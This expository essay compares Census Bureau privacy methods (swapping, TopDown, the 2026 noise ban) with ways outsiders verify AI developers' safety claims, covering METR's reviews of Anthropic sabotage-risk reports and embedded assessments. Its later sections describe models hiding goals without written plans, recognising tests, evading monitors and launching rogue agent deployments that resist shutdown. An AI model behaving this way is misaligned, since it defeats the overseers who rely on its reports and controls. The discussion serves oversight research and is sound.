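Most outsiders also cannot test a model without its safeguards. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to paying customers but limited Mythos 5.2, its counterpart without those safeguards, to vetted groups. If Fable refuses to help with a biological weapon, testers learn little about how useful its advice would be to someone who got around the safeguards or stole the model.

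A company's internal use of a model is even harder for outsiders to examine. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to customers, and that the risk depends on computing hardware and governance as well as on the model. Outsiders can test the model only in a chat window, but the same model poses different risks as an engineer's assistant that can change the company's own training software.

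Even for public models, the opportunity to check a score does not last. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. When a developer withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer rerun the tests behind its scores unless they have a copy they can run themselves, as they do with gpt-oss-20b. Census tables become easier to check with time because the original data eventually become public, but for most commercial AI models, the best time to check a score is while the model is still on sale.

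## Publishing the method while keeping the sensitive data closed

Outsiders cannot rerun a census, but for 2020 the Census Bureau let them examine the program that protected the data while keeping the records confidential. It could not safely have let them examine the program used for swapping.

### Why TopDown did not have to be secret

For example, Alice may want to know whether Bob, the only resident of his block, reported his race as "Some Other Race Alone." The block's true count for that answer is 1 if he did and 0 if he did not. Suppose the Bureau adds a random whole number k to the count before publishing it, and chooses k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Zero is then the most likely value, and large positive or negative values are rare. TopDown draws its noise from a bell-shaped distribution and uses a related measure of privacy, but the reasoning is similar.

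Alice sees a published count t. If Bob gave that answer, the noise must have been t − 1, and if he did not, it must have been t. These two values are one apart, so

Pr[t if he did] / Pr[t if he did not] = e^(−ε|t − 1|) / e^(−ε|t|) ≤ e^ε.

The ratio in the other direction has the same limit. This is the inequality that defines differential privacy, applied to a single table cell. Alice needs to know the program and ε to work out the ratio, so the limit already allows for an attacker who knows both, and hiding them would add nothing to the guarantee. The Bureau must still hide k, because Alice could subtract it from the published count.

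The strength of the protection depends on ε. If Alice starts out thinking that the two answers are equally likely, the published count can change her mind only this much:

| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Most confident Alice can become | Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 14 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 people |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.1 people |

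Each additional table that includes Bob gives Alice another clue, and the values of ε add up. Ten tables with an ε of 0.1 each can let her learn as much about him as one table with an ε of 1. The Bureau therefore set a total ε, which it calls a privacy-loss budget, and divided it among its tables and types of area.

Bailie and colleagues' ε of 18 or 19 for a procedure like the Bureau's swapping is far beyond the range of this table. Most of the doubt that swapping created for an attacker had to come from something other than the guarantee ε measures, and the Bureau relied on secrecy for some of it.

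### What the Bureau released

TopDown works in two stages. It first adds noise to counts from the original data, which produces the noisy measurement file. Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the counts for neighboring areas may not add up to the count for the area that contains them. The second stage, post-processing, turns them into tables of whole numbers that add up and match each state's exact population.

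The Bureau released material from both stages:

| Release | What outsiders could do with it | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Run TopDown on records of their own | Confirm that the Bureau had run the same program on the 2020 records |
| Demonstration data (the 2010 records after TopDown) | Compare TopDown's tables with the published 2010 tables | Separate TopDown's errors from those of swapping |
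| Error measures | See the average size of TopDown's errors, as the Bureau calculated it from the original data | Recompute the averages |
| Noisy measurement file for 2010 | Estimate the original counts, with a known margin of error | Learn the exact counts |

The demonstration data let researchers find a fault before the Bureau published any 2020 tables. Christopher Kenny and colleagues reported in 2021 that an early version undercounted racially mixed areas. The Bureau then raised the privacy-loss budget, which reduced the noise, and revised the post-processing. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) found that the problem had shrunk. Voting districts and similar areas that were 30 to 70 percent non-white were still undercounted, but only by about one to three people on average. They think the Bureau's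 changes may be the reason. Users of the swapped tables never had a chance to find such a fault in advance.

The noisy measurement file took longer. The Bureau first refused to release it and did so only in April 2023, after a lawsuit.

### Two runs of the same program

For their evaluation, Kenny and colleagues used three datasets made from the same confidential 2010 records. One was the official census, protected by swapping. The others were two separate runs of TopDown, which the Bureau had released in 2021 and 2023. They were lucky to have the second run, which existed because the Bureau had deleted the noisy file behind the first and had to create a new one for the 2023 release.

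The team could measure TopDown's errors in total population directly because, by the Bureau's account, swapping never changed a block's total, so the official 2010 count matches the original. The noisy measurement of a block's population was off by 39.1 people on average, and post-processing reduced that error to 4.9 in TopDown's count. Half of all inhabited blocks have 23 residents or fewer, so the noisy file is useless for most single blocks.

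Post-processing also made the smallest blocks about two or three people too large and large blocks too small, probably because the program cannot publish a negative number. When it raises a small block's count from −4 to zero, it adds four people and has to remove four elsewhere, since the state's total is fixed.

A census also contains ordinary mistakes. The Bureau's researchers estimated that missing some people and wrongly including others put the average block's count off by 5.5 people, and that errors such as misplaced homes added 1.5. Kenny and colleagues calculate that TopDown increased the variance of block populations by about 75 percent. TopDown's share of the total error was smaller for larger areas.

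The two runs allow a further calculation that does not require the true counts. Let y be an area's true count, b the part of TopDown's error that is the same in every run, and e₁ and e₂ the random parts in the two runs. The published counts are

Y₁ = y + b + e₁ and Y₂ = y + b + e₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes both y and b and leaves e₁ − e₂. If the runs are independent and each random part has variance V, the difference has variance 2V. Half the mean squared difference is therefore an estimate of V:

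V ≈ ½ × average of (Y₁ − Y₂)².

Four invented blocks show how it works:

| Block | First run | Second run | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 36 |

The squares average 14, so V is about 7 and the standard deviation is √7, or about 2.6 people. A real estimate would use thousands of blocks, because four are far too few.

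This estimate leaves out b, which can be a large part of the error. If b differs from area to area, the errors in the two runs are correlated, and the correlation equals b's share of the variance. For the voting-age population of towns and cities, the correlation was 0.63, so in this model 63 percent of the variance is systematic. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the share is roughly 40 percent because they square the correlation, which gives the share of one run's variance that can be predicted from the other. For the total population of tracts, the correlation was almost exactly zero, so hardly any of the variance was systematic.

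### What the new method revealed about the old one

Counts by race were harder to evaluate, because swapping had changed them and nobody outside the Bureau knew the true figures. Here the noisy measurement file was essential. Its errors average zero, they are independent of the swaps, and the Bureau published their variance, σ². If s is the error that swapping made in an area's count, then

average of s² ≈ average of (swapped count − noisy count)² − σ².

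Suppose the swapped and noisy counts for a large set of blocks have a mean squared difference of 109, and the noise has a variance of 100. Swapping then accounts for the remaining 9, which corresponds to a typical error of 3 people. The method is fragile because it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. With real data the result was sometimes negative, and the team replaced it with zero.

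Swapping and TopDown had similar errors at the block level, typically about three people in a racial group's count. That is small in absolute terms, but it can exceed the population of a small group on a block of 23 people. On average, neither method strongly favored one group over another.

The exception was in the largest cities and towns, where swapping tended to overcount white residents and undercount Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. Large cities usually have a smaller share of white residents than the areas around them, so we would expect this error if swaps pulled an area's makeup toward that of its surroundings, as they did in the simulations by Ballesteros and colleagues. The pattern is also evidence, from the real 2010 records, that households did not have to match on race, because swapping could not have produced it if they had.

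The noisy file can also help with a single large area. In the invented county with a published count of 400 Asian residents, the corrected count was 392 if the swap rate was 2 percent and 360 if it was 10 percent. Suppose the noisy measurement for that county is 365, with a standard deviation of 8. The original count was then probably between 349 and 381, which fits 360 well and makes 392 unlikely. The demographer would learn this without knowing the swap rate or the matching keys. For a small town, the noise would usually be too large to tell the two corrected counts apart.

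So outsiders learned more about swapping from the data the Bureau released about the method that replaced it than from anything it had released about swapping. Kenny and colleagues knew of no published error measures for swapping in 1990, 2000 or 2010, and asked the Bureau to rerun the 2010 program and publish some. They could not use the two-run estimate because they had only one swapped version of the census. Their margins of error for swapping's average bias depend on the plausible assumption that errors in different areas tend to offset each other, but they could not check it.

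### The 2026 ban

Publishing the method made its errors easier to measure, but also easier to attack. In a 2022 article, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that the Bureau's talk of noise stopped many users from seeing census figures as plain counts. The anger over counts by race was out of proportion to the change, since TopDown's errors in those counts were about as large as the ones swapping had introduced without users noticing. Critics had a better case on block populations, which swapping had kept exact and TopDown did not.

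In June 2026 the government ended the argument by banning both methods. The Department of Commerce ranked the ways in which the Bureau may protect its statistics:

| Method | Status under the order |
|---|---|
| Coarsening, such as rounding, ranges and larger groups | Preferred |
| Suppression | Last resort, where the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness |
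| Noise infusion | Never |

The order also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the national accounts. The order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) describes as an internal committee of 12, was responsible for applying it. The board issued its first rules in July.

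*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders, explaining those rules at a statistics conference in August, classed swapping as noise infusion because it changes the values in protected records. Before the order, the Bureau had still been considering swapping. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists three versions of it among the ten candidates for protecting block populations in 2030.

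The line between noise and coarsening is less clear than the order makes it seem. The board still allows probabilistic rounding, subject to approval for each product, except for the 2030 census. Such rounding might turn a count of 7 into 5 with 60 percent probability and into 10 with 40 percent probability. The result is right on average, but the procedure adds a random −2 or +3, which closely resembles what the order defines as noise infusion.

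According to Hart, one argument for the ban is that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said that under the order the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected." The argument has some merit, because a reader who knows that a count is rounded to the nearest ten also knows that the true figure is within five of it, while TopDown's error in a particular cell has no firm limit. But users of TopDown's tables could learn how large its errors typically were, and they had figures for areas that the Bureau may now have to merge or leave blank.

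Coarsening can also fail to protect people. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers in the field, describes a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any single business, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two of them. Say the totals are these:

| Total | Businesses covered | Employees |
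|---|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| Brewing in the county | Both breweries | 32 |
| Bottling in the county | Both bottlers | 13 |
| Publicly owned beer businesses | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 20 |

If a reader adds the brewing total to the publicly owned total and subtracts the South Bend total, the South Bend businesses cancel out, leaving twice the staff of the North Bend brewery (32 + 20 − 28 = 24). The brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the other three numbers can be worked out from the totals. Every figure in the table is accurate, visible and coarsened, but together they reveal exactly what the Bureau meant to hide. The reconstruction attack on the 2010 census worked the same way on a larger scale. To prevent it, the Bureau would have to withhold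 or blur more totals.

Dwork and the co-signers conclude that the order will make the statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. Dwork helped create differential privacy and so has a stake in its survival, but the brewery arithmetic does not depend on who presents it. The post also attributes the order to political interest. It quotes an organization founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status from the census.

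Groups that use the data worry more about losing it. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish. It adds that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that some critics of the 2020 system also oppose the order. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban will make some data impossible to publish. In Hart's account, they also maintained that no product would disappear entirely and that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is for policymakers to decide. Hart agrees that this is a policy question, and notes that the Bureau used to present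 its choice of ε as a technical matter, although it was a decision about how much risk to accept.

The first practical effect came in August, when the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey without setting a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order. The results came out on October 29 and were the survey's first under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). They covered areas with at least 65,000 people, with a smaller set of tables for areas with at least 20,000, thresholds the Census Bureau (2026) had announced beforehand. Small areas depend on the survey's five-year estimates, which are harder to protect. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027.

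The survey will not comply fully until 2029. For the 2030 census, the Census Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and ask for comments, which keeps one of the practices that allowed people to critique TopDown. Nobody has yet explained what will replace ε. One of the open questions Hart lists is how the Bureau will assess disclosure risk under coarsening and suppression.

### What AI developers can publish

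An AI developer can also separate its method from its sensitive material. The test setup, the scoring rules and the number of runs belong to the method, while the questions and transcripts may have to stay private. The developer has no equivalent of ε for measuring how much a published detail reveals, but for many details the answer is obvious. For example, publishing that the model had five attempts at a question does not reveal the question.

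A reporting standard can make it routine to publish such details. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM, which initially covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. Like a published algorithm, a completed template describes a procedure without proving that anyone followed it. But it makes omissions easier to notice, because readers can see which questions the developer was supposed to answer.

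Some testers already publish sample tasks along with their method. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published its testing code, both setups and 25 sample games. Samples show outsiders what kind of task a score is based on, but they may not be typical. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official setup, while its official score was 7.8 percent. If the other settings were the same, the public games were probably easier for the model or more familiar to it.

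Some testers, including Epoch AI, also repeat their runs. The two-run estimate from the census suggests a way to get more from such repetition while keeping the questions secret. Take the invented developer with 200 hacking exercises, and suppose that it runs the whole test twice and reports that the outcome changed on 30 of them. Each change counts as a difference of 1 and every other exercise as 0, so the average random variance per exercise is

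½ × 30/200 = 0.075.

The standard deviation of the overall score is then √(0.075/200), or about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points under the simpler formula, which treats all the exercises as equally difficult. Publishing the best of five runs would therefore raise the score by about 2.2 points on average, rather than about 4. Readers could work this out from the number 30 without learning anything about any individual exercise. As with the census, the estimate would miss any error common to both runs, such as a wrong answer key or contamination.

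The Bureau produced its demonstration data by applying its new method to a census whose results users already knew. A developer could similarly run its private test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and publish the score next to its own model's. If the open model completes 40 percent of the private exercises and the new model completes 62 percent, their odds of success are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 and 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, so the new model's odds are about 2.4 times as high. An outsider with a different set of exercises might find that the open model completes 55 percent of them, which is odds of 1.22. If the new model has the same advantage on that set, its odds should be about 3, and it should complete about 75 percent of the exercises.

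A result near 75 percent would support the developer's figure even though the two tests differ in difficulty. A result of 60 percent would need explaining, and the cause might be contamination, a setup that suits the developer's own model, or a difference in the skills that the tests require. The developer could also exaggerate its lead by running the open model badly. To guard against that, the developer could publish the setup and the open model's results on the sample questions, so that outsiders could rerun those questions and compare. They could keep doing so for years, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

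| What the Bureau published | Counterpart for an AI test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Test setup and scoring code | In use, for example by ARC Prize |
| Demonstration data | Sample questions | In use, for example by ARC Prize |
| Demonstration data | An open-weight model's score on the private test, as a yardstick | Inferred from the census |
| Error measures | Several runs, with their spread | In use by some testers |
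| Two runs on the same records | The number of exercises on which two runs disagreed | Inferred from the census |
| Noisy measurement file | Pass or fail for each numbered exercise, before the developer excludes any | Inferred from the census |

The last row would let readers see how much a score rose when the developer dropped questions it considered faulty. But a dishonest developer could make up the list of passes and failures as easily as the score.

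## Letting vetted outsiders see the confidential material

A reviewer who could read a developer's transcripts would notice if the developer had made up its list of passes and failures. A few AI developers have begun to show outsiders some of their confidential material, as the Census Bureau has long done with its records.

### Sworn researchers at the Census Bureau

An outsider can study confidential census records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility usually hosted by a university or other research institution. Besides passing the vetting and taking the oath, the researcher must propose a project that would benefit the Bureau's own programs. The records stay on the Bureau's servers, and Bureau staff check whether a result could identify a respondent before the researcher can publish it. Sworn outsiders face the same penalties as employees for leaking a record,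 including prison.

Nicolas Kim, in *The Effect of Data Swapping on Analyses of American Community Survey Data* (2015), used this kind of access to test swapping on true records from the 2007 to 2011 rounds of the survey in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Bureau had already swapped the public versions of these data, but the confidential file was unswapped and showed which tract each person lived in.

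Kim wanted to know whether swapping changes the apparent connection between two characteristics, such as age and marital status. He measured that connection with Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)) ).

Here n is the number of people in a table with k columns and r rows, and χ² measures how far the table is from one in which the two characteristics are unrelated. V is 0 if there is no connection and 1 if the connection is perfect.

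In an invented tract with 50 younger and 50 older adults, 10 of the younger and 40 of the older adults are married, so Cramér's V between age and marriage is 0.6. If swapping changes those numbers to 15 and 35, V falls to 0.4. The tract still has 50 married people and 50 younger ones, so a reader couldn't detect the change from either total, but age appears less strongly associated with marriage there than it really is.

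Kim wrote two swapping programs. Both exchanged households of the same size and matched people on gender and marital status. One chose people at random, and the other started with those whose characteristics were rarest. To score a person, the second program took the share of the group that had each of the person's characteristics and added the logarithms of those shares. It swapped the people with the lowest scores first. In a group of 50 with 10 married people and 25 men, a married man would score log 0.2 + log 0.5.

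Random swapping, which Kim tried on artificial versions of the data, pulled each tract's V toward the average for all tracts. This fits the later finding that swapping makes areas resemble their surroundings. Targeted swapping moved V in no predictable direction. Kim found the same instability in the true records when he ran the targeted program 1,600 times at each of 21 swap rates between 5 and 15 percent. The changes could be small; targeted swapping moved V by roughly 0.02 or less in two artificial tracts that he plotted.

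The Bureau also targeted unusual households, so Kim's result suggests that publishing the swap rate would have been enough for only some users. A demographer could have used the rate to correct a count, but would also have needed the rule that flagged households as unusual to correct the connection between two characteristics. Without that rule, they could not tell whether swapping had strengthened or weakened the connection.

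Kim could not publish a test of the Bureau's actual procedure because its details remained secret. He thanks Laura McKenna and four others for discussions about how the Bureau implemented swapping, but readers cannot tell how much they told him. His article does not compare the true records with the Bureau's own swapped file, which is the comparison users needed. A sworn outsider could evaluate swapping in part, by measuring what a similar procedure did to real records, but the public still did not learn what the Bureau's procedure had done to the published tables.

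A more prominent group of outsiders did not settle the matter either. For *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a National Academies expert panel examined the whole census, including its confidentiality protection. To illustrate errors in the detailed 2020 tables, the panel used 2010 data that the Bureau had run through its new method to show users how it would work. On swapping, the report says that data from earlier censuses had "passed users' face validity test for reasonable accuracy," meaning that the figures looked plausible to the people who used them. That is a weak test, since a block with no Asian residents looks as plausible as a block with three.

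The panel also notes that the Bureau now interprets its duty of confidentiality broadly, protecting even records of how the census was carried out, such as whether a household answered by itself. Outsiders therefore need special access to check the quality of the count as well as the effect of disclosure avoidance.

### METR's first review

No law like Title 13 governs outsiders who see an AI developer's confidential material. They usually sign a contract and make their own arrangements for keeping the material secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

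METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic gave METR four kinds of existing material:

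- the unredacted report
- a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team
- sample data from its tests of the model's behavior
- the evidence behind its earlier decision that the model was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked whether each was true. One was that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing down reasoning about deception or other misbehavior. A model penalized this way might learn to omit such reasoning instead of behaving better, and its written reasoning would then look more reassuring than it should.

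Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the public report could not have prompted this correction, because Anthropic had given the original answer in confidence.

METR also wanted to check the answers against the knowledge of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models than into older ones. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and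 that its methods would not have worked against a developer determined to game the review.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic argued that the model could hardly hide dangerous goals without planning the deception in writing, where monitors would probably see it. METR replied that the model might hide a goal by habit, without a written plan, especially after training that discouraged such writing.

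Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections before either document came out. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. These changes probably made the report better, but readers of the final review see little of what was wrong with the report's first draft.

METR let readers see more of the process in its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided the unredacted text and another internal critique, answered more than two dozen questions, and then revised its report. METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). The second review drops two significant and six minor issues that the revision had resolved.

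METR again agreed with the conclusion, which was that the risk was "very low but not negligible." Its main objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model recognized its tests and behaved differently in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model was unable to do. Despite its confidential access, METR relied partly on evidence any outsider could observe, saying it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

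### How METR judged the redactions

In both reviews, METR compared the unredacted text with the public version and judged the redactions by four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Short passages, mainly on training and on how its models differ | Five passages |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons hold? | Yes (preventing misuse and protecting commercial information) | Yes, but METR would have added operational security to the reason for one passage |
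| Balance | Do the redactions weigh Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's? | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the missing passages matter to METR's assessment? | Only those on computing power and on the differences between two models | They had no large influence on its conclusions |

The last criterion is probably the most useful to outsiders, because they can't judge it themselves. In October METR asked Anthropic to summarize the passages that mattered most, and Anthropic added a short description of the evidence to the public report.

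METR also confirmed in October that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers could therefore trust that the rest of the text matched what METR had seen, an assurance that users of the swapped census tables did not have.

But a check on redactions covers only what a developer wrote down and then removed. Anthropic told METR several things in private that never appeared in the report, and METR did not judge whether they should have. For example, one experiment seemed to show that the model was good at carrying out suspicious tasks unnoticed, but Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors. Because the report never mentioned these problems, its public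 version had no redaction there for readers to ask about.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's treatment of a small survey best illustrates what deeper access can add. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic relied heavily on the answers because the model had become too good for most of the company's autonomy tests. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

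Three of them had originally called it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but not the eleven whose answers implied less risk. METR wrote in its March review that all five had then changed their minds, and it warned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR learned more when it examined another Anthropic document that used the same survey. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic shared the survey questions and details of the follow-up. It also disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Only 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent, so the public claim about all 16 employees was wrong, as was METR's account in March.

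The questions revealed a bigger problem, which was that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance of having such a model within three months, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely." Anthropic was using the result to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and a 40 percent chance would not support that. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which METR thought might encourage reassuring answers.

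METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's document inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. But it agreed because its own tests and months of public use suggested that the model could not automate research. Anthropic was expected to correct the miscount, so METR also wrote an updated review, but it recommends that people read the original.

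METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, but unlike in the two earlier ones, its reasons in May were largely different from Anthropic's. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss this.

### Four developers at once

These reviews started from a developer's own argument. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May 2026, METR instead made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

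METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

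METR drew on its own tests, public information, and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. It also relied on the companies' assurances, including one that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

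The assessment covered models and internal work that no outside rerun can cover. METR also argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of one model at launch. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, in which case an assessment at launch comes too late.

METR's summary gives the main conclusions for the four companies as a group, so it loses some detail, as coarsened census tables do. Readers learn that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but not which company had the weakest.

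### How deep the access went

Two proposed scales help to compare these reviews. The first, from Brundage and colleagues, has four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of a particular system, similar to the outside testing that developers already arrange. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

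METR's three reviews of Anthropic belong near the bottom of this scale. Each covered all or part of a single document, lasted a few weeks or months, and depended on answers that METR mostly could not verify. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered more of what the companies do and used more of METR's own evidence, so it probably ranks somewhat higher. But it was a pilot covering a limited period, far from continuous checking.

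Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for something narrower, namely how much a developer lets outsiders see when they test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" but does not specify what that means, and they suggest three levels that could fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
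| AL1 | The tester sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | The tester also sees or controls some of the inner workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | The tester can examine the inner workings in full | Comprehensive |

METR's reviews of Anthropic fit this scale only loosely because METR mainly assessed arguments rather than running tests. The middle level seems right based on the information METR received. It saw internal critiques and unpublished data, but the confidential material it lists does not include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

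A high level on one scale can also go with a low level on the other. A tester might have full AL3 access to a model for a week and still give the public little assurance, because the developer could have supplied a different snapshot from the one it uses. An auditor who interviews staff and inspects records at random would be harder to deceive, even if they never opened the model.

### When the developer can block a review

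Bureau staff check a researcher's results for information that could identify someone. Anthropic had more control over what METR published. In October 2025 it reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes. For the reviews in March and May 2026, it could also veto publication, but did not. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and reported that the missing information was not important to its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

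How much a veto matters depends on whether readers know that a review is under way. Imagine 1,000 safety claims, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. A reviewer approves 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and the developers veto every unfavorable review. This is what readers would see:

| What readers see | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share that are wrong |
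|---|---|---|---|
| A favorable review | 720 | 60 | 8% |
| No review, although the reviewer had announced one | 80 | 140 | 64% |

Readers who knew about the reviews could treat the absence of a published one as a strong warning. Suppose instead that reviewers examine only a third of the claims and may not announce which. Of the claims without a published review, 560 would be correct and 180 wrong, so the share of wrong claims would be 24 percent, barely above the 20 percent that readers would have assumed without any reviews. Readers could not tell the claims whose reviews were vetoed from those that nobody had examined.

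Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so readers could have noticed a veto. This safeguard does not help if a reviewer softens its criticism to avoid a veto. METR denies that Anthropic's publication review changed its conclusions or tone in October. Readers have to take its word for that, although the blunt verdict in May suggests that the veto did not make METR timid.

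Readers also need to know what a reviewer stands to lose. METR says on its website that it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and it could not write these reviews without their cooperation. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR distanced itself from the idea that its early work with developers was an audit.

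### Access on the developer's terms

No sworn researcher can demand to see a developer's records, and a company can invite reviewers one month and not the next. For example, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of its August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

In October Anthropic went further than before and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September that his company would grant such access too. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers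 worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but agreed that it fell short.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its part of the pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to examine how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behavior:

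| Question | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| What can Transluce see? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |
| Who chooses its staff? | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Who decides on requests for more access? | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Who pays? | OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee |
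| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| What can it not publish? | Any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who sees the full findings? | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Outsiders can at least partly test released models themselves, so they need Transluce most for the internal ones. The board committee will see Transluce's findings on those models, which could lead OpenAI to fix a problem, but the public will have no way to know whether it did.

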